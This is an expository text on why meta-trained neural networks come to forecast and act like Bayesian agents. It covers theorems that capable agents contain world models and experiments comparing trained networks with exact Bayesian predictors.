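Within a large family of such costs, the KL divergence is the one for which splitting a decision into stages, such as choosing a group of options and then an option within it, always leaves the total cost unchanged. Under the other costs in the family, splitting the decision can reduce the total cost. Gottwald and Braun therefore suggest that the KL divergence may represent the part of the cost that no better strategy can remove. The search for a name is consistent with this, since halving the list takes about one comparison for each of the 10 bits.

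## Why trained agents should resemble Bayesian ones: the theorems

One way to reduce the computation an agent needs while acting is to do most of it in advance, by training a neural network on many sampled tasks. In *memory-based meta-learning*, the network has a memory, so it can adapt to a new task without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Although nobody programs Bayes' rule into such a network, there is a mathematical reason to expect it to forecast like a Bayesian whose prior is the mix of tasks in its training. Other theorems start from an agent's performance instead of its training, and show that an agent that does well enough on suitable tasks must carry certain information about its environment.

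### From log loss to the posterior predictive

Ortega and colleagues set out the argument from training in their 2019 report on meta-learning, starting with a network that only makes forecasts. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task θ from the prior P(θ).
2. Draw a sequence of observations from that task.
3. Show the network the observations one at a time, without ever revealing θ, and have it forecast each one before it arrives.
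4. Adjust the weights to reduce the total log loss of the forecasts.

The network's memory starts in the same state each time, so nothing carries over from the previous task.

Take the coin whose bias is either 0.25 or 0.75, with even odds. In 1,600 training runs, about 800 will have each bias. The first toss will land heads in about 600 of the high-bias runs and 200 of the low-bias runs. Among these 800 runs, the second toss will also land heads in about 450 + 50 = 500. The network has seen the same thing in all 800 runs, so it has to make the same forecast in all of them. If it gives heads a probability of q, its average loss on the second toss is

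−0.625 log q − 0.375 log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = 0.625. This is the posterior predictive that Bayes' rule gives after one head. A network that took the first head as proof of the high bias would forecast 0.75, and its average loss would be 1.009 bits instead of 0.954.

The same reasoning applies to every history. Tasks that make a history likely produce more of the runs that contain it, so those runs include each task in proportion to its posterior probability. Sampling does the work of Bayes' rule here, as it does in BAMCP, and log loss rewards the network for matching the resulting frequencies. In symbols, if P(x) = Σ P(θ) P(x | θ) is the overall probability of a sequence x, then a forecaster π has an expected loss of

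−Σ P(x) log π(x) = H(P) + D(P‖π).

The network cannot change the entropy H(P). The KL divergence is zero only if π equals P, and using P to forecast one observation at a time means forecasting with the posterior predictive.

The trained network needs only a quick calculation for each forecast, because the heavy computation happens during training. Researchers call this *amortised inference*, since the training computation is spread over every later use. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, applies the idea to *in-context learning*, in which a trained model adapts to the examples in its input without changing its weights. Fan's *Bayes gap* is the amount by which a forecaster's expected loss exceeds that of the posterior predictive.

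A small Bayes gap means that the network's forecasts are close to the Bayesian ones on most of the histories it encounters, but they may be far off on rare ones. If a history turns up once in a million runs and the network's loss on it is 5 bits higher than the Bayesian forecast's, the average loss rises by only 0.000005 bits.

The Bayesian forecaster that the network approximates also learns quickly. The earlier limit of 1 bit for two equally likely candidates is a special case of a general bound. If θ\* is the true task, then

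total excess log loss ≤ −log P(θ\*),

where the comparison is with a forecaster that knew the task from the start. If 1,000 tasks are equally likely, the total excess is at most about 10 bits, however long the sequence is. Over 10,000 observations, that is an average of 0.001 bits each.

The bound requires the true task to have a positive prior probability. A uniform prior on a coin's bias fails this requirement, because it gives every exact value of the bias probability zero. The excess can then keep growing, though slowly. The rule of succession gives 1,000 heads in a row a probability of 1/1,001, so if the coin always lands heads, the excess is about 10 bits after 1,000 tosses and 20 bits after a million.

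### What the memory has to keep

At each step, the network receives the latest observation and its own previous memory, and produces a forecast and a new memory. Anything it uses from earlier observations must therefore be in its memory. To reach the lowest possible loss, the memory has to keep everything relevant to all later forecasts, which makes it a sufficient statistic. The current forecast alone is not enough. For example, seven heads in ten tosses and one head in one toss lead to the same forecast, but after a further tail the two forecasts should differ.

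The memory may also keep more than it needs. A network could store head-tail and tail-head as different states and still make perfect forecasts from both, and log loss would not penalise the duplication. Ortega and colleagues note that training runs with different random starting points can therefore produce different sets of memory states.

Treating equivalent histories alike makes the problem easier to learn. If no two histories were equivalent, the number of cases to learn would grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

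The argument about memory is weaker for a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, because a transformer can look back over its whole input. The full history is always a sufficient statistic, so a transformer does not have to compress it to forecast well. Fan also points out that transformers process the position of each example, so their forecasts may depend on the order of the examples even when the ideal forecast does not.

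The data need not come divided into tasks. A network with a finite number of memory states that reads one endless stream must return to at least one of those states infinitely often. Ortega and colleagues treat each return to such a state as the start of a new task, where θ is the condition of the data source at that moment. Training on long stretches of the stream then amounts to training on many tasks. But nobody chose these tasks, so it is hard to control what the network learns from them.

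### Copying an expert or maximising reward

A network can learn to act by copying an expert. Suppose that an expert who knows θ supplies the best action at each step of training, and the network learns to forecast that action without knowing θ. By the same argument as before, the network's forecast for each action approaches the posterior probability that the expert would take it. If the network then draws its actions from this forecast, it performs Thompson sampling.

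Even a perfectly trained network of this kind can therefore do worse than the Bayes-optimal policy, as Thompson sampling did in the two-pull problem. The expert already knows the task and never needs to explore, so the network cannot learn to explore by copying it.

The network can instead learn to maximise its total reward, averaged over tasks drawn from the prior. The policy with the highest average is Bayes-optimal by definition. But nobody can supply the right actions as examples, because finding them is the problem the network has to solve.

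Ortega and colleagues describe one way to train such a network. The network estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward that will follow it. After each step, training moves the estimate for the last action towards the reward that action earned plus the estimated value of the next action. The network chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βq), where q is the estimated value. Training starts with β at zero, which makes the choices random, and gradually raises it until the network almost always takes the action with the highest estimate.

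The two-pull problem, with a left lever that succeeds 55% of the time, shows why β has to rise slowly. While the network still chooses its second pull at random, it makes no use of what it learns from the right lever, so starting with the right lever yields 1.025 successes on average and starting with the left yields 1.075. Once the network chooses its second pull well, starting with the right lever yields 1.108 and starting with the left yields 1.10. If β rose too quickly, the network would settle on starting with the left lever before it had learned to choose the second pull well.

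The final difference is also hard to detect, since each plan would need about 60,000 runs before the expected gap between their averages was twice its standard error. Training by reward therefore has the Bayes-optimal policy as its target, but exploration that yields only small gains may be among the last things the network learns.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

Learning from records of an expert's behaviour can go wrong in a less obvious way. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and an expert knows which. The lock on the box with the prize opens on half of all attempts, and the other lock never opens. The expert always tries the box with the prize. A network trained to continue records of the expert's attempts will correctly learn that whichever box the expert tries contains the prize.

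Now the network has to act on its own. It has no information about the prize, so it picks a box at random, say A. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in A. When the lock fails to open, the network attributes this to bad luck and tries A again. If the prize is in B, the network will keep trying A forever.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions, in which an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task. They can arise when a hidden factor, here the location of the prize, influences both the expert's actions and the observations.

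The network chose A without knowing where the prize was, so its choice is not evidence about the prize. Only the result of the attempt is. The correct update is

P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(oₜ | θ, earlier history, aₜ),

where aₜ is the action at step t and oₜ is the observation that follows. The mistaken update also multiplies by the probability that the expert would have taken each action if θ were the task. Leaving out these extra factors means treating the action as an *intervention*, a term from the study of causation for a change that comes from outside the system. After one failed attempt on A, the correct probability that the prize is there is 1/3, so the network should now favour B.

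If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, the network can even become more confident in a box after failing with it. Suppose the expert picks the right box 90% of the time on each attempt. Each time the network tries A and fails, the mistaken update multiplies its odds on A by nine, and the failure only halves them. After three failed attempts, its odds are about 91 to 1 in favour of A, when they should be 8 to 1 against.

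Better training can prevent this. *Shaking the foundations*, by Ortega and colleagues, describes an imitation method in which the network takes its own actions during training and the expert provides a counterfactual signal, indicating what it would have done in the same position. The network's actions then carry no information about the task beyond what the network had already observed, so it does not learn to treat them as evidence. An agent that learns from reward also trains on its own actions, which protects it in the same way.

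The problem also disappears if there is no hidden factor. If the expert had to find the prize using only the results in the record, its choices would add no information about the prize beyond those results, and a network could safely continue the record.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation shows what the best possible network would do. Whether a real network comes close depends on four conditions:

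- The problem must be realisable, which here means that the network can represent the ideal forecaster. If it cannot, training leads at best to the representable forecaster with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal one, and this may not match a Bayesian with any prior.
- Training must converge on the lowest loss. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption". A network that stops short of the minimum may still forecast well after common histories and badly after rare ones.
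- The memory must be large enough. A network that could remember only the last toss of the two-bias coin would forecast 0.625 after every head and 0.375 after every tail. Its average loss would stay at 0.954 bits per toss, while that of a network with enough memory would fall towards 0.811.
- The test tasks must come from the training distribution. A network that has trained only on biases of 0.25 and 0.75 has no reason to forecast well for a fair coin. The bound of −log P(θ\*) also depends on how common a task was in training. It allows an excess of 10 bits for a task that made up one run in a thousand, and sets no limit for a task that never appeared.

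The last condition also applies to sequence length. If training always stops after ten tosses, it does not determine the network's forecast for the fiftieth. The network may still continue the pattern correctly, but that depends on how it generalises, and the theorem does not guarantee it. For simple problems, researchers can check this by comparing a trained network with the exact Bayesian answer.

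### What a capable agent's choices reveal

The argument from training is of little use if nobody knows which tasks an agent trained on, but an argument from performance doesn't require this knowledge. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume only that an agent can achieve a wide range of goals, and prove that an observer could then reconstruct a *world model* from the agent's choices. A world model here is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

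In their setting, the agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer who can set the agent goals and see how it responds can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

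√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a button opens a door 30% of the time, and the agent has to press it 100 times. It can aim for the door to open at most r times or more than r times, and its first action commits it to one of these. An optimal agent picks the goal that is more likely to succeed, so it chooses "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" at r = 30, the median number of openings. The observer divides this switching point by 100 to recover the probability of 30%.

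An observer can learn almost as much from a much worse agent. An agent that needs only half of the best possible success rate can choose wrongly when r is between 28 and 31, because neither outcome is then much more likely than the other. But it still has to choose "more than r" whenever r is 27 or less, and "at most r" whenever r is 32 or more, so the observer can tell that the probability is close to 0.3.

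The general bound is looser than this example suggests. With P = 0.3 and a depth of 100, it allows an error of 0.065 for an optimal agent and 0.092 for an agent with δ = 0.5. It is also weak for rare events. For an outcome with probability 0.001, the bound at the same depth is about 0.0045 even for an optimal agent, more than four times the probability.

The result requires long-term goals. If every goal concerns only the next state, the agent just needs to know which action is most likely to achieve it, so it would choose the same action whether the success rates were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.3 and 0.2. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent's choices for such goals place no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

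They also tried the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents could handle deeper goals.

Earlier theorems drew weaker conclusions. Savage's theorem assigns beliefs to an agent with consistent preferences, but those beliefs need not be true. Richens and colleagues point out that the *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows only that, under strong assumptions, a system's controller follows a deterministic policy. That policy could take the same action in every state. The theorem therefore does not prove that anything that controls a system must be a model of it, although it is often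 summarised that way.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not cover agents that have to work out their task. In its setting, the agent always sees the state, and the transition probabilities never change, so the agent can learn them in advance. By contrast, an agent facing two unfamiliar levers has to infer something it cannot see.

### Agents that randomise or see only part of the state

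*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The extension requires the agent's failure rate δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two goals would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, even though its choices would reveal nothing.

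Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The observer can offer a choice between r successes in a row and s failures in a row, which have probabilities of p^r and (1 − p)^s. When the door opens 30% of the time, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row (0.343) to one success (0.3), and one success to four failures in a row (0.240). From these two choices, the observer can infer that p is between 0.276 and 0.318.

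Cifuentes proves that an observer can still recover the transition probabilities when the agent sees the state only partly, or not at all. This is possible even if all the states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. The agent can therefore achieve them by moving at random until it happens to have made enough attempts. Its only real decision is its first action, which commits it to one of the two goals. To choose well, it has to know which outcome is more likely, but it doesn't need to know which state it is in or whether it has achieved the goal.

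Cifuentes notes that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, the transition probabilities do not affect the observations, so an optimal agent does not need to know them. The theorem therefore shows that the agent must know something about how its environment works, but not that it tracks a hidden state.

### Bets that require memory

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) deals with hidden states by testing the agent's predictions directly. After some history, the agent bets on whether a certain event will follow if it takes a given series of actions. If the event has probability p, the *margin* m is the distance between p and 1/2. The better bet wins with probability 1/2 + m and the worse one with probability 1/2 − m.

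Suppose that the agent makes the worse bet with probability w. Its chance of winning is

(1 − w)(1/2 + m) + w(1/2 − m) = 1/2 + m − 2mw.

Nayebi measures regret as the share of the best possible chance that the agent loses:

δ = 2mw / (1/2 + m) = 4mw / (1 + 2m).

Solving for w gives w = δ(1 + 2m)/(4m). This falls as m rises, so if the margin is at least γ, then

w ≤ δ(1 + 2γ)/(4γ).

With a regret of 0.05 and a margin of at least 0.25, the agent makes the wrong bet at most 7.5% of the time. With a margin of 0.05, the limit rises to 27.5%. With a margin of 0.01 there is no limit, because even an agent that always made the wrong bet would have a regret of less than 0.05.

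The same reasoning works for averages. Suppose the agent's average regret over many bets is 0.05, and half of the bets have a margin of at least 0.25. On those bets, it can be wrong at most 15% of the time on average. Richens and colleagues assume a minimum level of performance on every goal, but Nayebi assumes only good average performance over a specified set of bets.

Two histories can end with the same observation but call for different bets. In the bandit with payout rates of 75% and 25%, if the left lever has succeeded three times and then failed, the posterior probability that it is the better lever is 0.9, so the next pull on it succeeds with probability 0.70. If it has instead failed four times in a row, the next pull succeeds with probability 0.256. Both histories end in a failure, so an agent that remembered only the last result would have to bet the same way after both.

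Nayebi's theorem about memory gives a lower bound on the regret of an agent that confuses such histories. The agent bets on success with the same probability q after both, so it is wrong with probability 1 − q after one and q after the other, or half the time on average. If both margins are at least γ, its average regret over the two histories is at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ). In the lever example, γ is 0.2 and the regret is at least 0.286. An agent with low regret on these bets must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two histories. Nayebi calls such a memory *belief-like*.

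Bets of this kind do not reveal how confident the agent is. Nayebi proves this with an environment that shows the same observation forever, either 0 or 1, where 0 is more likely. The best bet on every possible event is the same whether the probability of 0 is 60% or 90%.

An observer can measure an agent's confidence in an event by offering it a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An optimal agent bets on the event whenever the event is more likely than winning the lottery. Its choices across ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, would reveal the event's probability to within 0.05.

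This method needs an agent with very low regret. Nayebi proves that with K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, this limits the root-mean-square error to 0.067 for a regret of 0.001 and to 0.32 for a regret of 0.05. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, ignoring the agent and always guessing 1/2 would give an error of only 0.29.

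### Information without a Bayesian calculation

A belief-like memory need not contain a posterior. In the bandit with known rates, an agent could keep a running score, adding one for each success on the left or failure on the right, and subtracting one for each failure on the left or success on the right. Each point multiplies the odds that left is the better lever by three, so the score determines the posterior. But the agent could bet on the next pull of the left lever with no regret just by checking whether the score is above or below zero, without ever calculating a probability.

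The theorem requires even less than this, because low regret on those bets only requires the memory to separate positive scores from negative ones. Other bets require finer distinctions. The chance that the next two pulls on the left will both succeed is 44% when the score is 1 and 54% when it is 3, so an agent that bets on this event must distinguish the two scores. Nayebi accepts that what an agent must represent depends on the tasks, and that no theorem of this kind can show that it must make distinctions the tasks never test.

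Agents with very different mechanisms can also satisfy the theorem of Richens and colleagues. In the door example, the observer asks about many values of r, finds the switch and does the division, so an agent that looked up each answer in a stored table would pass the same test. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. The argument from training leaves the same question open, because log loss depends only on the forecasts, not on how the network produces them.

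Nayebi shows that two agents with vanishing regret on a rich enough set of bets must have equivalent memories, if we also assume that neither memory makes distinctions the bets do not require. Each state of one memory then corresponds to exactly one state of the other. Training does not guarantee that a memory leaves out unnecessary distinctions. Two networks could forecast the coin equally well while one stored only the counts and the other also stored the order of the tosses.

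## Experiments in which the exact Bayesian answer is known

If the argument from training is right, a network with memory will learn to forecast like a Bayesian whose prior is the mix of tasks in its training. To test this, researchers choose a prior simple enough that they can compute the Bayesian answer exactly. They train a network on tasks drawn from that prior and freeze its weights. Then they give the network and the exact Bayesian predictor the same new sequences, without identifying the task that generated each one.

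The usual measure is the Bayes gap, or *gap*, which is the network's average log loss minus that of the Bayesian predictor. On tasks from the training prior, a gap near zero means that the network's forecasts nearly match the Bayesian predictor's. For example, a network that forecasts heads with probability 0.72 when the exact answer is 2/3 has a gap of 0.01 bits.

### Coins, dice and levers

Mikulik and colleagues established the format for these tests in 2020 with 14 small problems, of which ten involved only prediction and four were two-armed bandits. In three of the prediction problems, the network predicted coin flips, with a different prior on the coin's bias in each. Three more used rolls of a three-sided die, and the other four used continuous quantities, such as noisy measurements of an unknown value. In all ten, a few running totals are a sufficient statistic, so the exact forecast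 takes one line of arithmetic. Two of the bandits had win-or-lose rewards, and two had rewards that varied continuously. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had its own task.

The networks were *LSTMs*, which read one observation at a time and carry a fixed-size memory from step to step. The memory held 64 numbers in the prediction problems and 512 in the bandits. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each problem, each starting from different random weights. Training minimised log loss for prediction and maximised discounted reward for the bandits.

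By the end of training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian agents on all 14 problems. For prediction, Mikulik and colleagues added up the KL divergences over the 20 steps and averaged the total over 500 episodes. The networks still performed well when episodes ran to 30 steps, although no training episode had lasted longer than 20.

The evidence from the bandits is somewhat weaker. Several policies can be optimal when two levers look equally good, so Mikulik and colleagues compared total rewards instead of individual choices. But an agent can miss useful exploration and lose very little reward. In the earlier two-pull problem, never exploring reduces the number of successes by only 0.008 out of 1.108. The reference policy was also not quite exact, because it used Gittins indices with a discount factor of 0.95, which are optimal for a game that never ends. At that discount,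 about 36% of the total weight falls after the twentieth pull, so the reference policy overvalues information near the end of a 20-pull episode. The results therefore show that the networks earned near-optimal rewards, but not that they made the same choices as a Bayes-optimal agent.

Mikulik and colleagues also followed the networks during training. Early on, the ten networks trained on a given problem behaved differently from one another, but they all ended up close to the Bayesian solution. We would expect this convergence if the Bayesian solution is a *fixed point* of training, meaning that training no longer changes a network that reaches it. The networks learned to handle some steps of the episode earlier than others.

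Mikulik and colleagues tested networks whose memory was limited to a window of the most recent steps. Short windows made performance much worse. With a window as long as the episode, the networks nearly matched the LSTMs on some problems, but on others their performance levelled off below that of the LSTMs.

### Comparing the computations

Two agents can give the same outputs but compute them differently. To compare the computations themselves, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of *simulation* from computer science. Machine M simulates machine N if we can translate each of N's memory states into one of M's states so that M then gives the same outputs as N and moves through the corresponding states as new observations arrive. If each machine simulates the other, their computations are equivalent.

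An exact translation is too much to expect of a neural network, so Mikulik and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to approximate one. They first compressed the LSTM's memory to the same number of dimensions as the Bayesian agent's sufficient statistic (two to four), which kept 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks' memories. They then measured how close the translated states were to the real ones, and how much the outputs changed when the other agent continued from a translated state.

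When the Bayesian agent started from a translated network state, it made almost the same forecasts as the trained network, or earned almost the same reward. But the networks did not always simulate the Bayesian agent accurately.

Mikulik and colleagues think the networks retain more information than they need, which log loss does not penalise. The Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may be in two different states. A translation from the network to the Bayesian agent can merge these two states, but a translation the other way would have to turn one Bayesian state into two network states, which is impossible.

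The procedure may also have contributed to the difference. When Mikulik and colleagues put a translated state into a network, they set all the discarded dimensions of its memory to their average values, so the network had to continue from a state it might never have reached by itself.

A control with untrained networks shows why the test has to compare outputs as well as states. In the bandit problems, translating states often worked about as well before training as after. A large random network tends to give every history its own memory state, so it preserves the whole history before it has learned anything about the task. Even when states and outputs both match, the translating network may do part of the computation. A successful translation therefore shows that the Bayesian statistics can be recovered from the network's memory, but not that the network uses them in the same form.

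### Longer patterns and random programs

Two counts are enough to summarize a coin's history because the order of the flips doesn't matter, but in most sequences order does matter. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) used sequences of bits in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of the bits just before it. For example, the next bit might be 1 with probability 0.9 whenever the last bit was 1, but depend on the last two bits when the last bit was 0. Each task is a tree of such rules. The algorithm *context tree weighting* computes the exact Bayesian forecast by averaging over all the possible trees, without listing them one by one.

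On sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training, the largest transformers matched this algorithm and the largest LSTMs came close. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs did best. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that the transformers may have failed because they used a fixed code to mark each position and had not been trained on the codes for positions beyond 256. If so, the failure may have had little to do with how the transformers used evidence.

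Grau-Moya and colleagues then replaced the trees with random computer programs, to approximate Solomonoff's prior. They generated programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps and trained networks on the outputs. Even this simple language produces a very wide range of patterns.

No computer can calculate the exact Solomonoff forecast, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared their networks with an upper bound on its loss. If a program that prints a sequence has a prior probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, for example, the exact forecaster's total log loss on that sequence is at most 50 bits. They calculated the bounds from shortened versions of the programs that generated the test sequences. All the networks had a lower average loss than the bound, although they never saw the programs. But many other programs may print the same sequence, and each adds to the sequence's probability,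 so the exact forecaster's loss could be much lower than the bound. The comparison shows that the networks learned a good deal about the programs' outputs, but not how close they came to the Bayesian answer.

### Structure that the network has to discover

*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses harder tasks that still have an exact answer to compare with. In its sequences, the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the current one. What follows one symbol is also evidence about what follows others, and a simple learner that kept a separate record for each symbol would miss this evidence.

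In one source, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of values, each from 1 to 8, that change independently. To forecast the next symbol, an agent has to learn two tables of transition probabilities with 112 free entries in all, compared with 4,032 if it ignored the pairs. The code that matches symbols to pairs is the same in every sequence, so a network can learn it once, during training.

With this visible structure, even a two-layer transformer came close to the exact Bayesian predictor. The gap between them was largest after 32 symbols, at 0.124 bits, and fell below 0.01 bits by 1,024 symbols. In two training runs of a four-layer transformer, the largest gaps were 0.044 and 0.049 bits.

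In another source, the code is hidden and changes with every sequence. Each of the 16 symbols stands for a pair of values, one from a set of two and the other from a set of eight. The agent can learn which symbols belong together only from how they follow one another. The exact predictor averages over all 259,459,200 possible codes. Feder and Urbanke trained each size of network twice, and the table gives both results. Regret here is the extra loss on the next symbol compared with an agent that knows the code and the transition probabilities.

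| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret after 1,024 symbols (bits) | Total loss above exact Bayes (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 and 0.134 | 108 and 105 |
| Two layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 and 0.120 | 100 and 99 |
| Four layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 and 0.056 | 89 and 37 |
| Eight layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 and 0.040 | 9.6 and 8.5 |
| Exact Bayes | none | 0.038 | 0 |

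A Bayesian who treated the 16 symbols as unrelated would have a regret of 0.124 bits at the same point. The two-layer networks did about this well, so they gained little or nothing from the hidden structure. In the first two-layer run, four times as much training reduced the gap only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits. Doubling the eight-layer network's training reduced its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. Feder and Urbanke conclude that the two-layer networks had reached the limit of their capacity. This is plausible, but the eight-layer networks also had a different learning-rate schedule, and the large difference between the two four-layer runs shows that chance matters too.

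The hidden code also provides a check on the earlier bound on total excess loss. With 259 million equally likely codes, a Bayesian predictor that doesn't know the code should lose at most 28 bits more in total than one that does. Over 1,024 predictions, the exact predictor lost 27.5 bits more than a predictor given the code. The eight-layer networks lost about nine bits more than the exact predictor. Their gap per prediction was about 0.02 bits after 256 symbols and 0.002 after 1,024. Feder and Urbanke suggest that forecasts are hardest to imitate in the middle of a sequence, when many codes have been ruled out but several plausible ones remain to average over.

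### Predicting a network's mistakes

All of these comparisons used tasks from the training distribution. The networks were trained to reduce their loss on such tasks, so a small gap mainly shows that training succeeded. Networks that compute their forecasts differently could all have small gaps on these tasks but behave differently on others.

A harder test is to change the source that generates the sequences. The Bayesian predictor keeps its old prior, which is now wrong, so its forecasts are no longer the best possible. Training never rewarded the network for making the same mistakes. If the network makes them anyway, and to the same extent, that is some evidence that it learned the prior's assumptions and not just a flexible way of fitting sequences.

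Feder and Urbanke tried this with the visible 64-symbol code. They scrambled the symbols' labels at the start of each test sequence and left them scrambled. A predictor that still reads the symbols with the old code sees two values that now depend on each other, but its prior rules out such dependence. No amount of data will correct the error, and its regret approaches

H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V),

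where U and V are the two current values under the old code, U′ and V′ are the next ones, and each H is the average entropy that remains once the predictor has seen the values after the bar. The first two terms give the predictor's loss when it forecasts the two values separately. The last gives the loss it would have if it knew the true probabilities.

For one group of test sources, this formula gives a limiting regret of 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor had a regret of 2.299 bits and the two-layer transformer had 2.309. The Bayesian figure is slightly above the limit because the sequence is finite. These errors are serious, since the formula implies a loss of about 5.3 bits even with unlimited data, while a predictor that knew the source would have a loss of 3.1 and random guessing among 64 symbols has a loss of 6. For another group of sources, with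 less predictable sequences, the formula gives 0.966 bits, and the two predictors had regrets of 1.039 and 1.040.

Outside the training distribution, equal regrets do not guarantee equal forecasts, because two predictors can be wrong in different ways. Feder and Urbanke therefore also compared the forecasts directly. After 1,024 symbols, the KL divergence between them was below 0.005 bits. Agreement was worse early in the sequence. After 32 symbols in the first group, the two-layer network's regret was 0.209 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's. Four-layer networks reduced this difference to about 0.06 bits.

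In a second test, Feder and Urbanke changed the source after 256 symbols, replacing the transition table for one of the two values or the tables for both. A predictor that treats the values separately should have twice as much extra regret when both tables change as when one does. At the end of the sequence, the network's extra regret was 0.350 bits when both tables changed, and twice its extra regret for one changed table was 0.345 bits. This doubling is weaker evidence of Bayesian inference than a match in total regret, because any predictor that handles the two values separately and in the same way would show it. Total regret matched too, at 0.416 bits for the network and 0.417 for the exact predictor.

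Feder and Urbanke also looked at two special situations within the training distribution. In the first, a symbol appears for the first time, so the agent has no record of what follows it. If all symbols in a source tend to be followed by the same ones, evidence from other symbols still helps. After 64 symbols, this evidence saved the exact predictor 0.799 bits compared with a uniform guess, and saved the network 0.793. In a source without this shared tendency, the network saved less than 0.0005 bits, so it did not infer a pattern that was absent from its training.

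The second situation concerned the value of copying, which means giving a higher probability to whatever followed the current symbol last time. Feder and Urbanke trained a second network on shuffled sequences, from which it could learn how common each symbol was but not which symbols followed which. On one type of source, the ordinary network's advantage over this one after 64 symbols was 0.263 bits, compared with 0.262 bits for the corresponding exact Bayesian predictors. When the order carried no information, both advantages were slightly negative. The agreement is less surprising here than on changed sources, but an average over all situations could have hidden a failure in either case.

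The match broke down in a test with coins. Feder and Urbanke trained a network on coins with a 20% or 80% chance of heads, then tested it on sequences where the chance switched from 20% to 80% after 128 tosses. At the switch, tails usually lead by about 77, and each extra tail multiplies the odds in favor of the 20% coin by four. A Bayesian predictor with this prior needs about 128 more tosses to return to even odds. The network recovered sooner, and after 228 tosses its regret was 0.17 bits lower than the Bayesian predictor's.

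This may be because the switched sequences produce histories that practically never occurred in training, so the network had no chance to learn the Bayesian forecast for them. After 228 tosses of an ordinary training coin, one side leads by about 137, but in the switched sequences tails lead by only about 17. A network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, for which small leads are common, stayed within 0.009 bits of its exact predictor in the same tests.

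### Networks trained on a prior for practical use

Training on a chosen prior is also a practical way to do statistics. A *prior-data fitted network* is a transformer trained on datasets simulated from a prior that its designers think suits real problems. A user gives it a real dataset, and it produces a forecast in one pass, with no further training. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced the approach and found that it approximated posterior predictives orders of magnitude faster than standard methods.

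One of its tests used *Gaussian processes*, which are priors over curves where nearby points tend to have similar values. A formula gives the exact Bayesian answer for these priors. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) reports that the network's 95% intervals were virtually indistinguishable from the exact ones. In that paper's own example, which used house prices in Sacramento, a network followed a Gaussian process closely except in areas with no nearby sales.

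The best-known application is TabPFN, which predicts an unknown column of a table from the other columns. According to Kang and colleagues, its second version trained on simulated tables with at most 2,048 rows but still did very well on tables with up to 10,000. Later versions have 18 or 24 layers instead of 12 and are much more accurate. These results do not show how closely TabPFN approximates Bayesian inference, because good performance on real tables depends on both the choice of prior and the quality of the approximation. Its designers specify the prior through a procedure for generating tables, and there is no formula for the posterior.

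Kang and colleagues also proved that a transformer can compute the exact kind of forecast that a Gaussian process requires. The mean of that forecast is

μ = kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹Y,

where Y contains the past values, G records how closely related each pair of past points is, k records how closely each is related to the new point, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Inverting the matrix in one step would be hard for a transformer. But it can approach the answer through a series of small corrections, with each attention layer making one correction.

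With a single past observation of 1, a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 1, the exact mean of the forecast at the same point is 0.5. If the estimate u starts at 0 and each layer adds 0.25(1 − 2u), the successive estimates are 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on. The error halves with each layer, so the estimate after eight layers is 0.498. Kang and colleagues prove that in the general case, too, the errors in the forecast's mean and variance fall exponentially with the number of layers.

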